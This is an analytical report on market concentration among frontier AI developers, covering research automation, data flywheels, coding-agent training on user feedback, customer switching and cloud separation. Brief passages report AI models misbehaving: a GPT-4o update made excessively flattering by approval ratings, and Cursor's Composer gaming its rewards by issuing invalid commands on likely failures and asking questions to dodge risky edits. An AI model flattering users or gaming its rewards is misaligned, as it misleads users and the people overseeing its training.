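Anthropic's own use of Claude gives some idea of how much computing this takes. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the monthly value of that use, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026 and passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in stock, in April.

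A competitor would have to pay Anthropic's prices for the same help from Claude. Serving paying customers costs Anthropic about 15 percent of what they pay, so a developer that owns a leading model may get research labor for around a seventh of its market price. The advantage is smaller when computing is scarce, because Anthropic then has to give up sales to use Claude for internal research. Competitors can also use open-weight models, which are cheaper but several months behind.

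### When a lead compounds

A better model can speed up the research that produces the next one, and the follower meanwhile catches up by copying methods and hiring people. A simple way to combine these forces is

yearly change in the lead = (*s* − *k*) × lead

where the lead is the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that separate the two developers. The leader gains *s* years of additional progress per year for every year it is ahead, and the follower recovers a fraction *k* of the lead each year by learning from the leader. The lead compounds if *s* is larger than *k*.

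Suppose the leader is half a year ahead and *s* is 0.5, so its better model adds 0.25 years of progress over the next year. If *k* is 0.3, copying recovers 0.15 years and the lead grows to about 0.6 years. If *k* is 0.6, copying recovers 0.3 years and the lead shrinks to about 0.45 years.

The value of *s* depends partly on how much of the research AI can do. It is higher if the leader uses its best model internally before releasing it, because a follower cannot rent that model. Limited computing power for experiments reduces *s*, since agents add little if they propose ideas faster than the company can test them. Harder problems also reduce it, because the leader must do more work for each improvement while the follower can still copy the result.

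*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. In its June report, Anthropic listed chips, energy and limited research judgment as possible constraints, though it thought a stall unlikely.

Automation could also reduce *k*. A researcher can resign and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, but an AI agent stays with its owner unless someone steals the model. If a few people direct thousands of agents, fewer employees will know how the next model works and be able to take that knowledge elsewhere. Ideas would then spread less through people changing jobs, even though a shortage of talent would be less of an obstacle to entry.

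Anthropic seems to expect *s* to matter a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making automated research the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. That warning assumes that rivals are also trying to automate research. Two leaders that automate research at the same speed could pull away from everyone else without either gaining on the other.

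The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are level, so there is no clear sign yet that one developer has pulled ahead, although unreleased models may differ more. METR's analysis found that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models alone but only 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was gaining on the others. METR offered two other explanations: earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

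The capability gap between leaders and followers may have grown faster than the lag in months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. If the frontier was moving 1.4 times as fast by then, a four-month lag was equivalent to 5.6 months of progress at the old pace, so the capability gap would have nearly doubled while the lag grew by a third. Both averages are rough, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later came out only 64 days behind, equivalent to about three months of progress at the old pace.

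## Whether more users make better models

Premise 4 is that usage, as well as talent, widens a developer's lead. In the proposed data flywheel, a popular model gives its developer more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If this loop were strong, the most popular developer would keep extending its lead, and a rival could not catch up just by raising money and hiring researchers.

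### Four advantages of having many users

People use the word "flywheel" for at least four advantages, which differ in whether they could leave one developer with the whole market.

A developer may learn from all its users and improve the model for everyone. If thousands of programmers reject the same kind of suggestion, the developer can train the model to stop making it, which also benefits customers who join later.

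An AI product may also learn about one user. A chatbot can remember that a customer is vegetarian, and a company can connect an AI system to its contracts and past customer complaints. This improves the product only for that user or company.

More users also bring in more revenue to spend on training. This advantage requires no user data, and Sutton's model already covers it. A newcomer can match that spending with investors' money, as xAI did.

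Finally, people may stay with a product out of habit or because switching takes effort. This keeps customers without making the product any better.

*Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, a set of lecture slides (Hagiu, 2024), distinguishes learning that improves a product for all users from learning that improves it only for the user it came from. The first creates a network effect, making the product more valuable to each user as others join. The second creates a switching cost that grows the longer a customer stays. This protects a developer's existing customers but gives a new customer no reason to prefer the largest developer, so three or four developers could each keep their own customers for years.

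### When learning from customers tips a market

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when a firm's data let it keep a market. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. All customers are alike, so the firm with the better offer serves the whole market in that period. Its product is worth

*s* + *f*(*N*)

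to each customer. Here *s* is the product's value without any user data, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market, and *f* is its learning curve, which rises with *N* until there is nothing more to learn.

A firm that wins today also gets the data that will improve its product tomorrow, so either firm may be willing to sell below cost. The entrant wins if its *s* exceeds the incumbent's by at least

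Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^*j* × [*f*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ + *j*) − *f*ₑ(*N*ₑ + *j*)]

where the sum runs over all future periods *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, i and e stand for the incumbent and the entrant, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's lead in learning, comparing a future in which the incumbent always wins with one in which the entrant does.

Suppose each period of serving the market adds 1 to the value of either firm's product, the incumbent has served it for five periods and the entrant for none, and δ is 0.9. The table shows how much better the entrant's product would have to be without user data.

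| Periods until there is nothing more to learn | Advantage the entrant needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4.2 |

In each case, the incumbent starts 5 ahead because of its data. If learning stops after five periods, the entrant can expect to catch up soon, so it can afford to sell at a loss until then. If learning continues for twenty periods, the incumbent stays ahead for most of that time, and the same five periods of data protect it about three times as well.

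Once a firm wins, it learns more and therefore wins every later period, which economists call tipping. But a firm with less data can still be the one that wins. If the entrant in the first row gained 2 per period, up to a limit of 10, it would win even if its product without user data were worth 2 less than the incumbent's. A developer with better methods of learning from data could likewise overtake one with more users.

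When firms learn only about individual customers, the same condition determines which firm wins, but separately for each customer. The winning firm also earns less, because customers who know they will become tied to a product demand a lower price at the start.

A market is more likely to tip toward one product when products learn both from each customer and from their customers as a group. Customers who expect to be tied to a product want one that other people's data will improve, so each tries to choose the product that the others will choose. Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen even if both products are free. An AI assistant with a good memory would fit this description if its developer also learned a lot from its users as a group.

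Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly, with opposite effects. It assumes that all customers are alike, so one firm always takes the whole market, but programmers and novelists may prefer different AI models. It also assumes that the losing firm can wait for its next chance at no cost, but an AI developer without customers would struggle to pay for its next AI model.

Hagiu also points out that a competitor can often make up for lacking an incumbent's data by buying data elsewhere, using public collections or designing better algorithms. This is usually easier than acquiring the users of a social network. The exception is an incumbent with customer data that nobody else can obtain, which Hagiu considers rare.

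### Evidence from web search

Web search is the best-studied product that learns from its users. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the car maker's site, the search engine can move that site up the page. Google has about 90 percent of the world market. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist and had acted anticompetitively, and in September 2025 ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors.

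*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Google's data would help Microsoft's Bing. It uses Bing's records to measure how the click-through rate, which rises when results are more relevant, changed for new queries as searches accumulated. Going from one search for a query to 5,000 raises the rate by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling. The paper estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

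Such a small improvement would attract almost no users. In the researchers' simulation of US desktop search, sharing the data left Google's share of the combined Google and Bing market unchanged at 88.9 percent.

One reason is that users respond weakly to quality. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's search results for part of this group. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true effect could also be as large as 9 points.

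Trying Bing changed more people's choice of search engine than being asked to choose one. Only 1.2 percent of Google users switched when the researchers asked them to choose. When the researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent switched, and a third of those kept it when they could choose again without payment. A further group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and 46 percent of those who accepted were still using it two months later. Many people who kept Bing said they preferred it, but slightly more said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

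Google's data therefore seem to protect it less than users' habits and unfamiliarity with Bing do. But even without these frictions, Bing's share would rise only from 11 to 24 percent in the simulation, because most people do prefer Google.

Allcott and colleagues describe their data analysis, which covers new queries and extrapolates to popular ones, as more speculative than their experiment. Bing also already had a lot of data, so the result is weak evidence about a search engine with hardly any users. If each doubling of data adds the same improvement, the first few thousand searches help far more than the next few thousand, and a newcomer would lack those first gains.

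The comparison with AI is still useful, because search should be a favorable case for the flywheel. A click is a clear sign of what the user wanted, and a program can learn from it automatically. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to interpret, because someone who stops typing may have found the answer or given up. But a language model may be able to apply what it learns from one conversation to very different ones, whereas a click on the car maker's site mainly improves results for "jaguar" and similar searches.

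A law requiring companies to share data could even harm customers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to sell at a loss to gather its own, so the incumbent can charge more in the meantime. The higher prices outweigh the later benefit of sharing only if the entrant's own product is fairly strong but not strong enough to win immediately. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright write that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

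### The case against a flywheel in AI

Goldstein and Salib dismiss user data as an advantage because developers now train models differently. When progress came mainly from predicting more human-written text, a company with more users had more text to train on. Reinforcement learning doesn't require customers, because the model practices in virtual environments that engineers build. Good environments are then the scarce input, and a developer with few users can build or buy them.

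Goldstein and Salib also contrast AI with social networks. A new Facebook user can connect with every existing user, so the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of users (they call this exponential, which overstates it). One more person asking ChatGPT for a recipe adds very little to what OpenAI already knows about such requests.

Goldstein and Salib suspect that beyond some point, more user data even makes models worse, and they cite an example from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signals that limited flattery.

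The episode shows that user approval can be a poor guide to quality. It is weaker evidence that user data are useless, because OpenAI had used one particular signal badly. The episode also matters for competition, since a flattering model might attract customers even though it gives worse advice. A developer could in principle keep gaining users and training on their approval without improving that advice, at least until users noticed the mistakes.

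The market's history is a better test. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products and the Microsoft products built on its models took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. By early 2026, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. No other dedicated model developer had comparable access to ordinary people's conversations, yet Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in model quality and overtook it in revenue.

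If such conversations improved models a lot, OpenAI should have built a clear lead. The conversations could still have a small effect that Anthropic's other strengths outweighed. The most valuable data may also come from a different kind of user. Anthropic is particularly strong in programming, where customers give models long tasks and then test the results.

### Coding agents that learn from their users

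Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually specific evidence from programming. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains this model on whether users accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

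0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to make suggestions only if users would accept them at least a quarter of the time. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. It can put a new version into use and collect enough responses for the next round of training in about two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Given the same number of opportunities, users would therefore accept almost as many suggestions as before or slightly more (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the gain in acceptance rate came from removing suggestions that people did not want. That makes the editor less annoying, but it does not show that the model became better at programming.

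Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. It trains Composer mostly in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The company therefore also trains on real users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. In a test comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

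These gains are modest, although they could add up over repeated rounds of training. The method also has a problem similar to OpenAI's. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training program discarded such attempts instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. They argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than an automated test. This is plausible when the signal is whether code stays in a project, but a model can much more easily earn a thumbs-up by giving a pleasant answer.

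GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reports a similar result for its Copilot assistant. *The road to better completions* says a new code-completion model had a 12 percent higher acceptance rate, and users kept 20 percent more of the text it suggested. GitHub had refined the model using developers' feedback, but these figures measure the combined effect of everything GitHub changed.

None of these results shows how much a company gains from having more users than a rival. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so ten times as many users cut it by about two thirds. A company with too few user responses to distinguish the signal from the noise could not copy Cursor's method. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data their training signal is noisy and needs large batches. But a company with 40 million requests a day might learn nearly as much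 as one with 400 million, or need a day to do what Cursor does in two hours. Hagiu and Wright analyze a learning curve of this shape, which is flat until a firm has some minimum amount of data, then steep, then flat again. Such a curve would exclude very small developers without helping the largest extend its lead over the next three.

Cursor's case also shows that a company can have the users without having the frontier model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a coding index when those models ran at lower reasoning settings. A task cost $0.44 on average with the fast version of Composer 2.5, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting in Anthropic's coding tool. Cursor's additional training in simulated environments probably explains much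 of this performance, but any benefit from user data went to a challenger that started with a model from a company behind the frontier.

The leading developers evidently also want such data. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on conversations and coding sessions unless users opted out. OpenAI already did the same with ChatGPT conversations. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default, which excludes much of the most valuable professional work. The change in terms is only weak evidence that the data matter a lot, because they cost Anthropic little to collect.

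User data could become more important as developers move beyond tasks that a program can check. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt that the volume of such data would be the bottleneck, and point out that the developer might have to pay the electrician instead of charging them. If so, a newcomer with money could buy the same data. An incumbent would have the advantage only if customers produced the data for free while using a service they already paid for, as Cursor's users do.

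### How easily customers switch

Even if user data improve models only slightly, a developer could keep its customers because leaving is inconvenient. Hagiu gives the example of a company that has customized ChatGPT Enterprise and is considering a move to Claude. Its employees' use has improved the system, and the company would lose at least some of that improvement by switching. A rule that let customers take their data with them might make switching easier, but usage logs contain information about the provider's product as well as the customer's business. The company's documents are easier to move, since it owns them and can connect them to another model.

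*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on how businesses choose models, covering OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. On OpenRouter, the leading developer changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of usage peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent around the middle, and xAI gained rapidly after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them existed in February.

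A data flywheel seems most likely in programming. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly preferred Anthropic's models until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, so a large lead in usage did not protect Anthropic from a newcomer there. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and Anthropic also sells its models in many other places.

Customers on Azure switched between models less. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still used one model for over 90 percent of their work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting. Even this limited use of multiple models probably overstates competition between developers, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, and a firm that used two models may have bought both from OpenAI.

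Fradkin (2025) found in an earlier analysis of OpenRouter that applications commonly used several models at once. Together with the Azure results, this suggests that switching depends a lot on how a customer buys models. An application that reaches every model through one connection can try a new one in an afternoon, while a firm with a single supplier has to negotiate a contract and repeat its security checks to switch.

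Many companies host the same open-weight models, so customers can switch hosts without changing models, but fewer do so over price than one might expect. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains only slightly more than 10 percent in usage in the short run, though they warn that this estimate is preliminary. That is a small gain for nearly identical products, and it is consistent with the large price differences they found between hosts of the same model.

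New models also take few customers from rival developers. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, most of its usage came from older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate fall in the use of other models. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a workshop summary from the MIT FutureTech research group, concludes that most users of a new Claude model do not come from Gemini.

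Market shares can therefore change quickly even when customers are loyal, because the market has been growing so fast. If usage triples in a year and every existing customer stays, a newcomer that wins half of the new usage ends the year with a third of the market. If usage grows by only 15 percent, winning half of the new usage gives it less than 7 percent. In a slower market, newcomers would have to win customers from other developers. Habit and customized systems would then favor the developers that already had the customers, whether or not user data had improved their models.

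## Which advantages separation would remove

Premise 5 is that the pressures that concentrate development in a few companies do not depend on owning chips or cloud services. We can test this by asking, for each advantage of today's leading developers, whether a developer could still have it while renting all its computing at the published price from a company with no stake in its success. If so, separation would not remove that advantage.

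### Sorting the advantages by source

| Advantage | Source | In the separated industry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority when chips are scarce | Ownership and contracts | Partly removed | Clouds have no model of their own to favor, but long contracts still come first |
| Cheaper in-house chips | Ownership | Mostly removed | Every developer pays the chip designer's and the cloud's profit margins |
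| Inside knowledge of other developers | Cloud partnerships | Mostly removed | Clouds still see their customers' usage, but have no model to improve with it |
| Equity from cloud companies | Ownership | Removed | The rule forbids these shareholdings |
| Profits from other businesses | Depends on the business | Partly removed | Cloud and chip profits can no longer pay for models, but advertising profits can |
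| Discounts for large, long commitments | Size and credit | Survives | The same discount can be open to everyone and usable by only a few |
| Scale in research | Revenue and investors | Survives | A larger budget still buys more experiments at the same price |

Separation would stop cloud companies from putting their own models first when chips run short, but customers could still buy priority. During the shortage of late 2023, one developer told reporters that nobody could get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, quote this remark in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

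In-house chips can be cheap because they are well designed or because their owner doesn't charge itself a profit margin. Other developers can already use the designs. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. But only the owner avoids the margin. Korinek and Vipra list avoiding a markup at every stage among the benefits of integration. Separation would take this benefit away from Google DeepMind without making computing cheaper for anyone else.

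The margin could be worth a lot. If an integrated developer paid 30 percent less for computing than its competitors (an invented figure), it would save about $3 billion on a bill the size of Anthropic's for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $567 million.

Separation would affect developers' access to profits from other businesses unevenly, because developers may still own applications. If Meta sold its data centers, it could keep Facebook and its AI laboratory, and advertising would still fund its models. Google DeepMind could rely on search advertising only if Alphabet chose to keep DeepMind rather than its cloud or chip business.

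The argument for few developers depends most on scale in research, an advantage developers can have without owning chip or cloud businesses. In Sutton's model, developers buy their inputs on equal terms from the start, and only competition in research spending limits their number. So premise 5 holds for the main mechanism. The other advantages are more complicated, because several of them have helped to pay for additional developers.

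### Integrated and independent developers

Owning large shares of the world's AI computing power has not put Google or Meta well ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of that power at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100 equivalents, and that Meta owned about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, while Google DeepMind used its parent's chips and cloud. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX have trailed despite their money and data centers.

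A developer whose parent company owns chips benefits less than one might expect, because the parent has other uses for them. Google says that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs systems that recommend content. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind used about a third as much computing as Google owned, and slightly less than OpenAI rented. Google also cannot rent chips to customers while Google DeepMind is using them.

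These comparisons are a poor test of what would happen under separation, because the independent developers relied on integrated companies for both money and computing. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly known. The record of the integrated companies is also hard to interpret. According to FTC staff, executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. A company that reasoned this way might have weak models because it had chosen to rely on a partner's, and that weakness would be little evidence about the value of owning a cloud.

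A better test would be a frontier developer that rented its computing and took no money from chip or cloud companies, but none exists. Even xAI, which entered faster than anyone else, built its own data centers.

### What the cloud partners provided

The FTC staff used company documents up to September 2024 to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or measure the effect on competition, and their published report redacts many names and figures. It is still the most detailed account of what these partners gave each other.

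| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the latest investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The last column shows why cloud companies were such willing investors. Suppose a cloud company pays $4 billion for shares in a developer, which promises to spend the money on the cloud company's services. If those services cost $2.4 billion to provide (an invented figure), the cloud company has acquired the shares for $2.4 billion, while a pension fund would have to pay the full $4 billion. FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending".

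The cloud company also has some protection if the developer fails. One cloud company told its managers that it could resell the computing capacity it had built for its partner or use it internally. This makes cloud companies unusually suitable backers for a risky developer, and separation would remove those backers.

The partnerships also brought discounts on computing, some much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, although the staff could not tell how they compared with other private deals. Developers got help from the cloud companies' engineers and advised those companies on the design of new chips, but they could do both under an ordinary contract.

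In return, cloud companies learned a great deal from the developers they partnered with. One saw its partner's revenue trends every week. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, a permitted form of distillation. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. If the industry were separated, cloud companies would have no models of their own to improve with this knowledge, so developers would have less to fear from their suppliers.

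### Borrowing and renting without a shareholder

By 2026 Anthropic could raise very large sums without selling shares to a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

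About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic itself, borrows the money from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

Broadcom, a chip company that profits when customers install TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors charged 8.5 percent on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and a weaker claim on the equipment.

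If the $24 billion had also cost 8.5 percent, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher, which is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic was spending on computing by the third quarter of 2026. A developer of Anthropic's size could therefore afford that rate without the guarantee. Whether it could borrow the full amount at that rate is less certain, because investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent might have wanted a higher rate to lend seven times as much.

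Another $15.2 billion pays for five data center sites. Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer, in exchange for its support.

A ban on shareholdings would not cover these guarantees. Google would probably have to give up its rights to TeraWulf shares, since chips and data centers would have separate owners. An independent TPU business would also have less money than Google to back its guarantees, and a regulator might object if it guaranteed one developer's debts and refused another's. But a chip company would still want to sell chips, and could offer guarantees on published terms.

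Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. This is convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, but a new developer has no comparable revenue to promise to lenders. A lender earns only interest if the developer becomes the next Anthropic and may lose much of its money if the developer fails, so shareholders are better placed to take that risk. Debt can therefore replace cloud companies' equity more easily for leading developers than for new ones.

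Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX without such elaborate financing. It gained more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month, and immediately raised its customers' usage limits. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX told investors the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". SpaceX, an integrated company, supplied a direct competitor because it had spare chips and the competitor had paying customers.

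But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). If Grok became more popular, SpaceX could take the chips back for its own use. A neutral owner would not have that motive, though it might still end the contract if another customer offered more. Google's contract with SpaceX allows the same notice after the end of 2026, according to Robonomics' *SpaceX*.

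### Who would pay for a fourth or fifth developer

A newcomer would need about $58 billion to match Anthropic's R&D spending of $19.4 billion a year for three years before earning much revenue. By the end of 2024, the three partnerships in the FTC study had provided a total of $24.3 billion to two developers. Of that, Anthropic received $10.55 billion from Amazon and Google, about twice the gap between its expenses and its revenue in 2025.

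The stock market can supply money on the necessary scale. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic raised about $79 billion in its listing, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. But it already had annualized revenue of about $81 billion. Public investors may be willing to fund a fourth frontier developer only after it already looks like a frontier developer.

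Governments and companies outside the technology industry are also paying for AI models, though on a smaller scale. Cohere, a Canadian developer, expects €500 million (about $573 million) from the German retailer Schwarz Group. A consortium backed by the Canadian government could add $3 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Together, these sums would pay for less than ten weeks of R&D at Anthropic's rate of spending. The French developer Mistral raised a similar amount, €3 billion, in September 2026. Funding on this scale can sustain a developer with a narrower aim, but not one trying to match the leaders' general models.

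Even Schwarz, which invests in Cohere, has its own cloud business, StackIT. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that StackIT will supply Cohere with computing and that Schwarz is building a data center for 100,000 AI chips. Under strict separation, Schwarz would have to choose between StackIT and its shares in Cohere.

Application companies are probably the best remaining candidates to fund a frontier laboratory. Meta has the profits to do so, and under separation it would also have the proceeds from selling its data centers. Very rich founders are another possibility, as Musk showed with xAI. An ordinary start-up, even one with talented staff, has neither source of money.

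Separation would affect the current leaders and later entrants differently. OpenAI and Anthropic were small when they took cloud companies' money, and they now have enough revenue to raise money elsewhere. A rule adopted today would make them replace those shareholders, but they would keep what they had built with the money. A new developer would have to start without cloud companies' money. For this reason alone, separation could leave fewer frontier developers than an industry where several cloud companies each back a different one.

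Separation could also help newcomers. Cloud companies have mostly invested in developers that were already among the best, and they have little reason to finance competitors to those developers. If they had to sell their shares, newcomers could no longer raise equity from them. But the cloud companies would also no longer lose anything when a newcomer took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would have one less reason to refuse it computing on good terms.

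### Neutral clouds and their largest customers

A cloud company with no stake in any developer should want many of them as customers. When several developers bid for the same chips, it can charge more, and it loses less if one of them leaves. If two developers bought most of the world's computing, they could make cloud companies compete to offer them better terms. Such a company might therefore help smaller developers grow, perhaps with short contracts or payment in installments.

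Internal documents give this prediction some support, since at least some cloud managers evidently saw disadvantages in depending on their largest customers. According to the FTC staff report, one cloud company complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, and linked the discounts to hoarding. In 2023, one cloud company also regretted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for short periods but could not sign long contracts.

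Yet they continued to favor those customers, and most of their reasons would remain after separation. A data center takes years to pay for, so whoever builds it wants a customer who will stay. Fluidstack signed an initial ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, but lenders still wanted Google's support. A developer with 18 months of funding cannot credibly promise to pay rent for ten years, no matter who owns the building.

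Google advertised about 56 percent off certain GPU services for customers who committed to three years. A developer who could not commit would pay almost 2.3 times as much for the same computing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, that developer would be about four months behind one with the same budget who could commit.

An equal-terms rule would not necessarily remove large developers' price advantage. A cloud company could publish one price list for everyone, with its best prices for contracts of a gigawatt or more. Only a few developers could use those prices, but the company could defend them on the grounds that such contracts lower its risk and selling costs. A regulator could require discounts to reflect real savings, which would stop a large customer from getting a better price merely because it is large, but the customer could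 still get a discount for the savings its contract produces.

Large buyers also affect what everyone else pays. In May 2026, Epoch AI identified Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of the year's tight supply and of a roughly 30 percent rise in hourly GPU rental prices. Separation would not reduce their demand. In April alone, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity.

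Switching suppliers is costly too, which favors developers that can afford to work with several. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and public changes to its code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. Anthropic can pay engineers to support three kinds, so it can bargain with more suppliers than a small developer can.

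I expect the advantages of large buyers to outweigh the clouds' interest in having many customers, at least while chips are scarce. Cloud companies least need new customers during a shortage, even though newcomers are safer customers then because the cloud can quickly rent their chips to someone else if they leave. In a glut, cloud companies would have more reason to seek out small developers, and the leaders' long contracts could become a burden.

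### Mergers between developers

Under a separation rule, OpenAI could still try to buy Anthropic, since both are in the model layer. Ordinary merger law would decide whether the deal could go ahead. The 2023 US merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. When two companies merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares.

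The result depends heavily on which companies count as the market. Meta and SpaceX are the two smallest of the five developers in the earlier calculation. Using shares of computing as a rough substitute for sales, a merger of their AI businesses would raise the index among those five by about 326 points, from 2,219 to 2,545, and would be presumed harmful. If the market were all the world's AI computing, the merger would add only about 48 points. The merging companies would prefer the second definition, and could point to dozens of other language model developers to support it.

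No two frontier developers merged in 2025 or 2026, but there was one serious attempt. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk that included xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, so no competition authority had to rule on it.

Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September 2026, reportedly worth $20 billion and still subject to regulators' approval. Deutscher puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million, and 中财网 reports that Aleph Alpha had already shifted from frontier models to software for integrating AI. The merger would hardly affect concentration at the frontier. It suggests that smaller developers see an advantage in combining, though both companies also stress their appeal to customers who want AI that American technology giants don't control.

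The other large deals crossed layers or industries. SpaceX acquired xAI entirely with its own stock (CIO and Leader, *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*). The acquisition did not reduce the number of model developers. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A separation rule could make such an inquiry unnecessary if it treated Hugging Face as part of the model or application layer.

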